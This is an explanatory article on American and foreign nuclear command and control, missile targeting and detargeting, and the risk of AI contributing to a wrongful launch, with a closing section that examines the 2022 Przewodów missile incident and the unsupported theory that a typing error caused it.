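# Nuclear command and control and the risk of a launch triggered by AI

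## What has to happen before a nuclear weapon is launched?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. Every nuclear-armed state has some form of it. The American system is the best documented, and it grew piecemeal from the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of the equipment is old, and the Pentagon is replacing it. The 2025 edition gives a budget forecast of $154 billion for running and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034. The new equipment will use more software, which raises the worry that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could set off a nuclear launch.

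AI could trigger a nuclear launch by producing or sending the order itself, or by misleading the people who do. How plausible each route is depends on which steps a launch requires, who takes them, and what those people can check.

American planners build the system around two demands, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, even in the middle of an attack, and no weapon may ever go off without that order. The military calls the first demand positive control and the second negative control (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). The two conflict because an extra check makes a wrongful launch less likely but also adds a point at which a broken radio link or a missing officer could stop a rightful one.

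### From a heat plume to a conference call

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president does not need anyone's agreement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its brief on launch authority, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

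Military planners prepare strike options long before any crisis. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), they pick targets, match weapons to them and keep the plans current, while lawyers review the results. The resulting short list of options stays near the president at all times.

In a surprise attack, the first warning comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large missile's exhaust about a minute after liftoff. The satellite data go immediately to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

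The warning system relies on two kinds of sensor, a practice the military calls dual phenomenology. Analysts compare independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault or natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both. But the warning teams have to report how confident they are (none, medium or high) about four minutes after launch, when the radars may not have detected anything yet. Knight-Boyle notes that a president might order a launch before the ground systems have added any information.

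If confidence is medium or high, the president joins an emergency conference. Insiders give different accounts of how this happens. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the call builds from the bottom up, with increasingly senior people joining, although in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Others describe something as informal as a call to the president's mobile phone. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others should also join, but they may not. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that sometimes none of the advisers checked in during exercises and real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

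### From the president's choice to the crews' keys

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds the list of options. A former aide compared the list to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can pick from it, do nothing, or ask for something new. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take more time than a crisis allows. (Knight-Boyle writes that the football also holds secure communications equipment. Blair writes that it doesn't.)

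The president then has to prove his identity by reading a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to the Pentagon command center, which checks it. This code doesn't unlock any weapons, despite the popular phrase "the nuclear codes". The command center then writes the launch order, called an Emergency Action Message. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the time to fire, codes that authenticate the message and codes that unlock the missiles.

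Launch crews receive the launch order within seconds. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Blair points out that if the codes match, the crews assume the president gave the order, even though the command centers hold all the codes the message contains. The crews are a limited safeguard because they can check the codes but not what the president saw or whether it was true. The people sending the message also make mistakes. Blair knew personally of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

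What comes next depends on the weapon.

Land-based missiles sit in silos and are grouped into squadrons of 50. Five crews of two officers control each squadron. After authenticating the order, each crew enters the number of the strike plan, which selects from stored target data, and then unlocks the missiles. At the set time, both officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes out of five launch the missiles, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. This arrangement favors "always" because a squadron can fire even after an attack has knocked out most of its launch centers.

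On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that the fire-control system needs. A launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. According to Blair, if an order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, the boats would surface to confirm that it was valid, which could expose a forged order.

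Bomber crews also need a code from outside before they can arm their weapons. If they start from American bases, they then fly for about eight hours, which gives leaders time to reconsider. Leaders have no such time after launching a missile, because nobody can recall or disarm it in flight.

If an attack destroys the fixed command centers, aircraft take over. The E-6B can pass orders to submarines and launch the land-based missiles from the air. The E-4B serves as a flying command post. Cortino and Murphy write that one is always airborne, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes. Hays adds that if the ground centers stop working, a senior officer aboard the airborne post may direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing down authority. The public record is therefore clear that only the president can order a launch while the president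 is alive and reachable, but not about who can order one after that.

### How many minutes are left for the decision

The most detailed public timetable is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. It assumes that Russia attacks with land-based missiles and that the president wants to fire back before they land, a choice usually called launch on warning.

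| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' heat |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; radar confirmation arrives between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and authenticates; the Pentagon sends the launch order |
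| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

That leaves seven minutes to decide, while evidence is still coming in. Other estimates are similar or shorter. The Congressional Research Service reports a figure of less than ten minutes. In his 2018 article, Blair put it at six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates two to three minutes at best once officials have worked out whether the alarm is real. These figures are expert reconstructions, and nobody has timed a real decision.

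A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. In Blair's timetable, the steps before the president's deliberation take ten minutes, and the steps between the decision and the first launch take about five. That leaves no time for the decision, so unless everyone involved works faster, the president can't launch before the first warheads land.

The deadline exists because an attacker can destroy the silos and command centers. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can take off early, so a president could wait and retaliate later. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack, and that having both a fast and a slow option helps deterrence. Blair thought that this underrates the pressure to launch quickly. He described exercises in which officers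 push the president to approve a launch quickly, a practice known as "jamming", and quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that the system drove the president towards launching under attack. A president can therefore wait, but the procedures and rehearsals favour the fast option. This is perhaps the most important fact about the chain for the question of AI, because people have very little time to notice any mistake a computer makes in the first ten minutes.

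There is less time pressure when the president starts the process. Kehler said that an unexpected order would lead him to ask what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. Officers must also refuse an illegal order, although the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Blair was sceptical because the Pentagon sends the launch order directly to the crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same moment, too late to stop it. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since people have a chance to object while the president is still talking to them but almost none after the order has been sent.

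### Locks, pairs and unlikely accidents

Several barriers prevent anyone from skipping the chain. One is the two-person rule, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* chapter calls the most important part of procedural security. At least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to spot the other doing something wrong.

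A Permissive Action Link is a lock on a weapon, or on the system that carries it, that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. American weapons do not all have the same devices, but crews of long-range missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside the crew, so two officers who agreed to launch without authorization would still lack that code.

The warhead also has its own barriers, including two switches called stronglinks that isolate the firing parts. Each opens only for one particular pattern of electrical pulses. The first pattern represents human intent, so a person has to enter it and designers may not store it in the weapon. The second typically comes from sensors that detect the weapon's proper flight path. Other parts, called weaklinks, fail early in a fire or crash and disable the warhead. Before a weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance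 of a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any credible accident. These are design requirements, not measured rates, but they suggest that a stray signal is unlikely to set off a warhead.

### How other states differ

Launch procedures differ in other nuclear states. Britain keeps its own nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has no silos that an attack could destroy and much less reason to launch quickly. The prime minister authorises any launch, and leaves a handwritten letter on each submarine for its commander in case an attack destroys the government. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases like the president's. Russia also has Perimeter, a backup system built to pass on a launch order if the leadership is dead. China has pledged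 never to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally stored most warheads apart from their missiles, although the Pentagon believes it is moving towards launch on warning.

India and Pakistan both give the launch decision to a body instead of one person, at least formally. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* names these bodies as India's Nuclear Command Authority and Pakistan's National Command Authority. India, Pakistan and China haven't published anything like the American handbooks on how a crew authenticates an order, so claims about what a machine could or couldn't do inside their systems deserve less confidence than claims about the American system.

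### Three kinds of wrongful launch

The term "accidental nuclear war" covers three different cases, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

- **An unauthorised launch** is one that nobody with the legal power to order it has ordered. Rogue officers could cause it, and so could an intruder who forged a launch order well enough that honest crews obeyed. Codes, locks and the two-person rule are the defence.
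- **A mistaken launch** is one that leaders properly order because they believe something false, such as a warning of an attack that isn't happening. The defences are independent sensors, sceptical analysts and time.
- **An accidental launch** results from a technical fault or a handling error, without any decision to fire. Here the protection comes mostly from engineering: stronglinks, weaklinks and careful procedures.

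American rules cover these cases very unevenly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, which require measures to prevent deliberate launch without proper orders, inadvertent launch, unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means", and a nuclear explosion in an accident. Its glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of something, with no absolute assurance that it won't happen. The department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, describes the earlier standards as substantively unchanged since 1960.

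None of the four standards would stop a mistaken launch. If a president orders a strike because of a false warning, the order comes from the proper authority, the codes match, and every lock opens as designed. Knight-Boyle similarly judges that a launch without a presidential order is extremely unlikely, while launches based on miscalculation are much harder to prevent. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and crew errors, whereas current proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike.

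### Which machines, and which humans

"AI" covers several technologies that fail in different ways. The oldest related technology is fixed-rule automation, where engineers specify in advance how the machine responds to each input. A coded lock works this way, as does a program that uses a missile's speed and direction to calculate where it will land. The rules may be bad, but engineers can read and test them.

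In machine learning, a program finds patterns in a large set of examples. A typical military use is computer vision, which picks out objects such as missile launchers in satellite images. These systems can be very accurate on material that resembles their training data but fail oddly on material that doesn't. This is a serious problem for early warning, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on.

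Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text and generate more of it. They can summarise reports or propose options, and a wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that these models may pose a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests, because analysts outside the nuclear system could use them in assessments that later reach nuclear decision-makers. He also sees a danger in AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions across computer systems with little or no supervision.

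The standard safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a weapon cannot be used until a person takes a positive action. This is stricter than letting a machine proceed unless somebody objects in time. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the American government promised to keep a human in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning systems as well as the launch. But a person can be in the loop without having good information or enough time to question it. For example, a president who picks an option in minute 16 of a false alarm would still count as a human in the loop, as would the officers who turn their keys six minutes later.

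## Who sets a missile's target, and does that step guard against a false launch?

When a launch order comes, crews of American land-based missiles pick from plans that are already stored. The argument that a machine can't launch a missile alone because a person has to type in its coordinates is therefore wrong about what happens at launch for these missiles. *Single Integrated Operational Plan*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, says that turning political guidance into a full war plan took up to 18 months. Under President Clinton, the plan held four major attack options and 65 limited ones.

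### How a place on a map becomes target data

Besides the target's latitude and longitude, a ballistic missile needs data calculated for its particular silo and target, because gravity near the silo and winds over the target affect where the warhead lands. The Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) makes one specialist unit, the 625th Strategic Operations Squadron, responsible for producing and verifying this data. A targeting program simulates the missile's flight using the silo's exact position, local gravity, average winds and air density, the missile's mass and the warhead's fuze settings. It then sends the encoded results to the silo.

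The squadron supplies the underlying data on compact discs, which travel to the missile bases under two-person control. An officer at the base compares each disc's label with a current list, and staff confirm that the base's equipment can read the disc. If a disc fails either check, nobody may use it until the squadron resolves the problem.

Each Minuteman III, the only American land-based missile in service, stores four sets of target data, one for each possible mission. It also stores an execution plan, which contains the attack options and the launch timing. The launch order includes a few characters that identify an option. A database in the launch center links each option to a command number, and the crew puts the missile's stored plan into effect by sending the matching command instead of entering target data.

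The published American procedures don't describe launch crews typing in coordinates when the order comes, and there would hardly be time for it. In Blair's timetable, aiming the missiles is one of several steps that crews finish within two minutes. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, recalls practising so often that he and his crewmate could launch scores of missiles within one to two minutes of receiving an order.

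People can still type target data in a launch center at other times. The targeting program accepts input from a disc, another computer or a keyboard, and has a shortcut that fills in stored values. But this is separate work. The Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Operations* (2018) lists pending targeting actions among the things crews hear about before a shift, along with weather and road conditions. Headquarters can also send new target data by landline or satellite directly to the launch center's weapon-control computer, so no one has to retype them.

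Submarine missiles seem to work the same way, since they also use targets stored in computers, but their procedures are less public. China, India and Pakistan have not published their procedures, so it is also unclear whether anyone there enters a target by hand.

### From turning the missile to pressing a key

Targeting used to involve much more physical work. In *ICBM Command and Control*, Major Lance Adkins of the US Air Force describes how technicians aimed the first Minuteman missiles by rotating the missile together with the device that aligned its guidance system. Later models could take new targets electronically, although technicians at first had to carry tapes to each silo. The Command Data Buffer, which the Air Force began installing in 1973, let crews send new target data from the launch center by cable. In the mid-1990s, the REACT consoles replaced the crews' older equipment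 and automated more of the work.

| Method | One missile | Whole Minuteman force |
|---|---|---|
| Tapes carried to each silo | No figure found | Weeks |
| Command Data Buffer | 25 to 40 minutes | About 20 hours |
| REACT | A few minutes | Less than 10 hours |

The times for the whole force come from *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on an enthusiasts' website. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* gives a few minutes for tasks that took thirty or forty minutes on the older system. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, another enthusiast source, gives 25 minutes per missile for the older system, with each squadron able to retarget only one missile at a time. These figures are fairly consistent, since 50 missiles at 25 minutes each take about 21 hours.

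All these times are for loading new targets. In a launch, the missile switches to a target it already stores, which is much faster.

REACT also joined two jobs that used to be more separate. One part of the console handles messages from headquarters and passes instructions to the part that controls the missiles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* notes that the console still takes two people to operate. That protection is separate from slow targeting, and modernisation has steadily made targeting faster. Adkins describes a proposal for fibre-optic cables that could send new targets to a whole wing of missiles in fractions of a second. The same cables could cut the launch centers in each squadron from five to one.

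### The promise to aim at the ocean

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by 30 May they would stop aiming their long-range missiles at any country. Until then, American missiles on routine alert had used settings from real war plans. The White House (1994) said the control settings would change so that three types of missile contained no target information. The Minuteman III would be aimed at a point in the ocean, because its older computer needed a constant reference for alignment.

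Other states made similar promises. Britain and Russia agreed to detarget in February 1994, and in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state.

Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that the American and Russian detargeting steps were "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". According to his research, Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim all of Russia's silo-based missiles at the United States in ten seconds. The United States could re-aim its missiles at Russia just as quickly.

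Nobody outside Russia could check this, because the agreement had no provision for verification, but a Russian commander said something similar in public. J. Michael Waller's *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative (House, 1997)* (1997) quotes General Igor Sergeyev, then head of Russia's missile forces, who told American television in 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles "in a matter of minutes". Sergeyev had a reason to make his forces sound ready, and his estimate is longer than ten seconds. Either time is still short enough for missiles to be retargeted while leaders decide whether to launch.

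Blair also said that neither country had removed the wartime targets from its missiles, which seems to conflict with the White House's description of three American missile types. A possible explanation is that the targets for those missiles stayed in nearby launch computers. Storing targets there instead of in the missiles makes little practical difference if the computers can load one within seconds.

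The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports the argument of the pledge's supporters that a missile launched by accident would not reach a strategic target. Blair agreed about American missiles, which he said would land in the ocean. But he testified that a Russian missile would automatically switch back at launch to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. Detargeting therefore protects against an accidental American launch, but perhaps not against an accidental Russian one. It does nothing to stop a launch order, because carrying out the order includes choosing a wartime target.

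In May 1997 Yeltsin announced, apparently by mistake, that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to another promise to detarget. Removing the warheads would have been a stronger measure, because putting them back is physical work that could take days or weeks.

### Where people really do programme each strike

The idea that people programme a missile before it flies is much more accurate for conventional cruise missiles. These fly low and follow a planned route, some for more than 2,000 kilometres. They compare readings from onboard instruments with a stored sequence, correct their position by satellite, and identify points along the way.

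Bellingcat's *The Remote Control Killers Behind Russia's Cruise Missile Strikes on Ukraine* (2022), a six-month journalistic investigation with The Insider and Der Spiegel, identified 33 military engineers who appeared to plan these routes. The engineers belonged to the Main Computation Centre of Russia's General Staff and worked in three teams, one each for a sea-launched, a ground-launched and an air-launched missile. One member told the reporters anonymously that the engineers programmed the routes manually. They simulated the complete flight and put the plan on a rugged memory stick, which went to the launch site to be inserted into the missile.

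Much of the evidence came from leaked phone records, in which calls among the engineers and their commanders peaked before large strikes. This is only a correlation, but the engineers' training, photographs of them in uniform and the anonymous member's account also suggest that they were involved in the strikes. Most of the people Bellingcat contacted did not reply or denied any involvement.

All this human work did not keep the missiles away from civilians. Strikes on 10 October 2022 killed at least 20 people, and missiles damaged homes, kindergartens and playgrounds. Bellingcat suggests three possible explanations for strikes like these: the missiles strayed from their routes, the intelligence about the targets was bad, or Russia meant to harm civilians. Manual programming protects against none of them. An engineer who enters a route correctly can't stop a later malfunction, and may have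 no way of knowing that the intelligence is wrong. If the attack was deliberate, the engineers were helping to carry it out. (The claim that a typing error sent a missile into Poland a month later would also place a mistake at this stage, but it has no supporting evidence, and Polish investigators found that the missile was a stray Ukrainian interceptor.)

The ground-launched and air-launched missiles in the investigation can reportedly be adapted to carry nuclear warheads, so a nuclear cruise missile might need the same kind of route planning. But planners could do that work in advance and store the result, as they do for ballistic missiles.

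### Aiming is separate from authorising

Entering a missile's target coordinates is a separate step from authorising its launch. A state can control targeting very carefully and still have weak control over launch authorisation.

Setting a missile's target is separate from authorizing its launch. Before 1994, American missiles routinely stood on alert with wartime targets already selected, so the remaining barriers were the launch order, the codes and the crews. A valid order can launch missiles even if nobody has entered a coordinate for months.

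Blair testified in 1997 that Russia's General Staff could launch land-based missiles directly from war rooms near Moscow, bypassing the crews in the field. Together with Signal-A, this would let the same headquarters aim and fire missiles without anyone at the launch site entering anything. His description is nearly thirty years old, but in such a system, manual targeting by a crew would not guard against a false launch.

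Entering targets by hand does little to protect against any of the main kinds of wrongful launch. In an unauthorised launch, someone who could forge a launch order would only need to name a stored option. In a mistaken launch, the coordinates may be correct. If a president orders a strike on Russian silos because of a false warning, entering the coordinates carefully only makes the missiles more likely to hit those silos. In an accidental launch, the useful protection is the ocean setting, which works because nobody has selected a wartime target.

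Targeting could block a launch in one way. A Minuteman can't launch without valid target data, so a state could keep the data away from its missiles and make it slow to load. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair proposed something close to this, an "operationally meaningful" form of detargeting that would take many hours to reverse. He recommended it with reservations because other countries would find it hard to verify. The delay would protect against a hasty launch whether a person or a machine loaded the data.

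### Manual steps that catch mistakes, and those that don't

A step that requires a person does not necessarily check whether the action is right. A crew member who copies a number from a message into a console may not detect an error, and can introduce one. Blair warns that a single wrong digit entered by a launch crew could switch war plans and make the difference between striking remote missiles in Siberia and destroying Moscow.

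A step catches errors when it compares the entry with something else, as the Command Data Buffer did. While one launch center sent new target data to a missile, a second center continually cross-checked the data, and any mismatch stopped the change. Adkins explains that the check was meant to prevent sabotage, but it could also catch some innocent mistakes. It requires a second launch center, so a squadron with only one would need a replacement for it.

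In independent double entry, two people enter the same data separately and a computer compares the two versions. If each person mistypes one entry in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will get the same entry wrong only about once in a million times, and they will make the identical mistake even less often. The comparison would therefore catch almost every typing mistake. But if both people copy from the same incorrect sheet, their entries will match and the comparison will miss the error.

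A range check is simpler. Software rejects a value outside set limits, such as a target that the missile can't reach. This would catch a coordinate on the wrong side of the world, but not one for a town 20 kilometres from the right one.

The Air Force also has an independent contractor check the software for anything that could contribute to an unauthorised launch or send a weapon outside the boundary of its planned target. Some of the programs that produce the databases don't have nuclear certification, but the programs that verify those databases do. If somebody loads the wrong software or disc at a silo, under the rules units should consider taking the missile off alert and making sure it can't launch until they have investigated.

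These are serious precautions against sending a missile to the wrong place. They test whether the data match the plan and whether the programs work safely, but not whether the attack that prompted a launch order is real, which they can't determine.

### Delay, witnesses and the chance to refuse

Manual targeting still has some value as a safeguard, most clearly because it takes time. That gives leaders a chance to change their minds and other people a chance to find out about the plan. Bellingcat found that calls among the Russian engineers began to increase on 2 October, eight days before the large strike. For American test launches, the 625th Squadron must deliver the target data at least 60 days beforehand. A wartime launch has no such delay, because planners have already prepared the data.

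Manual work also means that more people know about a strike. Reporters could find the Russian team partly because dozens of people had to talk to one another, and one of them was willing to explain the process. If a few people could prepare a strike at a single console, fewer would know about it.

Finally, anyone whose work is necessary might refuse to do it. An engineer planning a route has days to question why the target is a power station, while a launch crew has perhaps two minutes and no evidence to weigh. The crew's training also makes refusal less likely. Blair writes that he and his fellow trainees signed documents declaring their unreserved willingness to carry out a real launch, and that a typical missile officer went through hundreds of mock launches.

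## What missile landed in Poland in November 2022, and what does it show?

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, a missile struck a farm site in Przewodów, a Polish village about seven kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Polish investigators concluded that it was a stray Ukrainian interceptor. By 16 November, another explanation was circulating, that a Russian planner had typed the wrong coordinates into a cruise missile. There is no evidence for this, and even if it had happened, it would only weakly support the argument that a machine couldn't launch a missile alone because people still enter targets by hand.

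### The first day

On 15 November 2022, Russia bombarded Ukraine's power system. *Assessing the Causes of the Przewodów Incident* (Cazalet, 2022) cites a Ukrainian Air Force count of about 90 cruise missiles, of which the force claimed to have shot down 73. About half of Kyiv lost power. A missile killed a woman in an apartment building there, and Michigan Public (2022) reported the next day that it was unclear why Russia would have targeted the building, or whether Ukrainian air defences had hit a missile heading somewhere else. With so many missiles and interceptors in the air, it was hard to tell who or what had caused a given explosion, even in the capital.

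The missile in Przewodów came down at about 3:40 p.m., next to a tractor at a grain dryer. That evening the Associated Press mistakenly reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. Its *Correction* (2022) later traced the mistake to a senior American intelligence official who had spoken anonymously. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, the agency's rules required an anonymous source to be in a position to have direct knowledge, and a news manager to know who the source was and approve the use of the information.

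Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia that evening, saying that "Russian missiles hit Poland" and calling for action, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. His foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, dismissed the idea that the missile was a Ukrainian interceptor as a "conspiracy theory" promoted by Moscow (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). Russia's defence ministry denied any strike near the border. It then said its specialists had recognised parts of a Ukrainian S-300 air-defence missile in footage from the village, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian MoD denies strikes upon Kyiv and near Polish border* (2022).

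Poland and its allies were more careful. President Andrzej Duda said on the first evening that there was no evidence of who had fired the missile. President Joe Biden, at a summit in Bali, said its trajectory made it "unlikely" that it came from Russia (Kim, Miller and Balsamo, 2022, *Biden says it is ‘unlikely’ missile that killed 2 in Poland*). On 16 November NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile was the likely cause, but that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility because Ukraine had been defending itself.

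Zelensky replied that he had "no doubt that it was not our missile", and Ukraine asked for a joint examination of the site. A senior Ukrainian security official offered to hand over "evidence of the Russian trace", according to The Kyiv Independent, but gave no details in public. By 17 November Zelensky was saying that nobody knew for sure what had happened, although he still believed there had been a Russian missile.

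### What the investigators found

Early physical evidence pointed to Ukraine. On 17 November, Jakub Kumoch, the Polish president's foreign-policy adviser, said a Polish-American team had calculated the missile's direction and fuel use from its remains and the depth of the crater (The Kyiv Independent, *Polish official*). Later that month, Duda said investigators had established that the missile was Ukrainian. He also said that the second of the two missiles initially reported in Poland had fallen in Ukraine (The Kyiv Independent, *President*, 2022).

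In September 2023, the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported Polish investigators' final conclusion that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had killed the two men and could not have come from Russian territory (as summarised in European Pravda's *Polish Investigators Say Ukrainian Air Defence Missile Fell in Przewodów*, 2023). The newspaper identified it as a 5V55, a missile fired by the S-300 system, and said it had gone out of control. Prosecutors reportedly also knew where in Ukraine it had been launched, but their spokesman told reporters that the expert opinion was confidential, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site. Two days later Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister and prosecutor general, said publicly that the opinion "categorically states that this missile was Ukrainian" (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrainian missile fell in Przewodów in 2022*, 2023).

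A later letter to parliament from a deputy justice minister, Myrcha (2024), describes the investigation. Investigators searched the site, collected missile fragments, questioned dozens of witnesses and obtained material from the border guard, the security service and the military's air operations centre. A military research institute gave an opinion on the missile's type, flight path and launch site. Poland was still waiting for Ukraine and the United States to answer its requests for information.

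UNN's *Poland suspends investigation into missile crash in Przewodów village* reports that prosecutors suspended the case because Ukraine was not cooperating. They therefore haven't determined who was responsible for the deaths. The public also doesn't know exactly why the interceptor went out of control.

Outsiders can't check the calculations in a confidential report, but there are good reasons to trust its main conclusion. The fragments photographed in the village match the missile the investigators named. Poland was also one of Ukraine's closest supporters and had little to gain from blaming it. Babel notes that CNN reported that Ukraine's military had told the United States and other allies that it had tried to intercept a Russian missile near the site. Ukraine's public position at the time of the 2023 findings was still Zelensky's denial.

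Hungarian Conservative's *Poland’s Ex-President Duda Exposes How Ukraine Tries to Pull Allies into War* reports that in September 2025, after leaving office, Duda agreed that Zelensky had pressed him to say the missile was Russian. Duda said he saw this as an attempt to draw Poland into the war. This is one participant's account of a private conversation. If it is accurate, a leader whose country was under attack urged an ally to accept a false explanation while the investigation was only beginning.

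### Why "Russian-made" misled people

Many early reports, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland* (2022), called the missile "Russian-made". The phrase may have been correct, but it didn't show who fired the missile, because Russia and Ukraine had both inherited the S-300 from the Soviet Union, which designed it. Ziobro's statement on 16 November shows how easily people could confuse where the missile was made with who fired it. He announced that searchers had found the remains of a "Russian" S-300 missile, and explained in the same sentence that both countries' forces used it, as Radio Lublin (2022) reported.

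The missile's place of manufacture is also uncertain. According to Cazalet, a Moscow design bureau developed the 5V55 and a plant near St Petersburg made most of them, but a factory on the outskirts of Kyiv made some too. Ukrainian companies also serviced the missiles and their engines. Cazalet thinks the origin matters less than who launched the missile. If it was a 5V55, he thinks Ukraine almost certainly launched it, because he estimates that the nearest Russian units with this type of S-300 were more than 800 kilometres away, many times the missile's range.

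The phrase "Russian-made" was still in use long after the confusion had ended. When a Russian cruise missile fell in Poland in July 2026, the American television station KQ2 described the 2022 incident as an earlier case of a "Russian-made" missile landing there. A reader could easily conclude that Russia had fired both.

### Kyiv's latitude, Lviv's longitude

The typing-error theory appeared in *Poland strike* (Harding, 2022), an article published on 16 November in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Polish security sources told the paper that Russian planners might have confused two targets and entered Kyiv's latitude with Lviv's longitude. The article presented this as one of several possibilities and also quoted an analyst who thought the available evidence pointed to a Ukrainian S-300.

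Visegrád 24, a social media account that covers eastern Europe, spread the idea further. It posted coordinates for Przewodów, described them as the latitude of Kyiv and the longitude of Lviv, and suggested that someone might have made a mistake. The post drew more than 5,000 engagements. The theory probably seemed more believable because Bellingcat had recently identified the engineers who appeared to programme Russia's cruise missiles. On the day of the strike, one of Bellingcat's investigators posted that the engineers had been "inputting the missile flight paths, again".

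In November 2022, Newsweek's fact-checkers agreed that the coordinates were similar but called the conclusion "entirely speculative". They found no other evidence for it and rated the claim "Unverified". The Polish findings of 2023 are much stronger evidence against the theory, because they rule out a launch from Russia and identify a type of missile that doesn't fly to typed coordinates when it is chasing an aircraft or another missile.

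The coincidence is also less impressive than it first looks. The distances in this table are calculated from the coordinates in Harding's article and Newsweek's fact check.

| Point | Latitude (north) | Longitude (east) | Distance from impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact in Przewodów | 50.4746° | 23.9230° | 0 km |
| Place given by Visegrád 24 | 50.4710° | 23.9343° | 0.9 km |
| Kyiv's latitude with Lviv's longitude | 50.4501° | 24.0297° | 8.0 km |
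| Landing point given to The National | 50.4501° | 24.0311° | 8.1 km |
| Central Lviv | 49.8397° | 24.0297° | 71 km |

A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, and a degree of longitude this far north is about 71 kilometres. The mixed-up point is 0.0245 degrees (2.7 kilometres) south and 0.1067 degrees (7.6 kilometres) east of the impact. The straight-line distance is √(2.7² + 7.6²), or about 8 kilometres.

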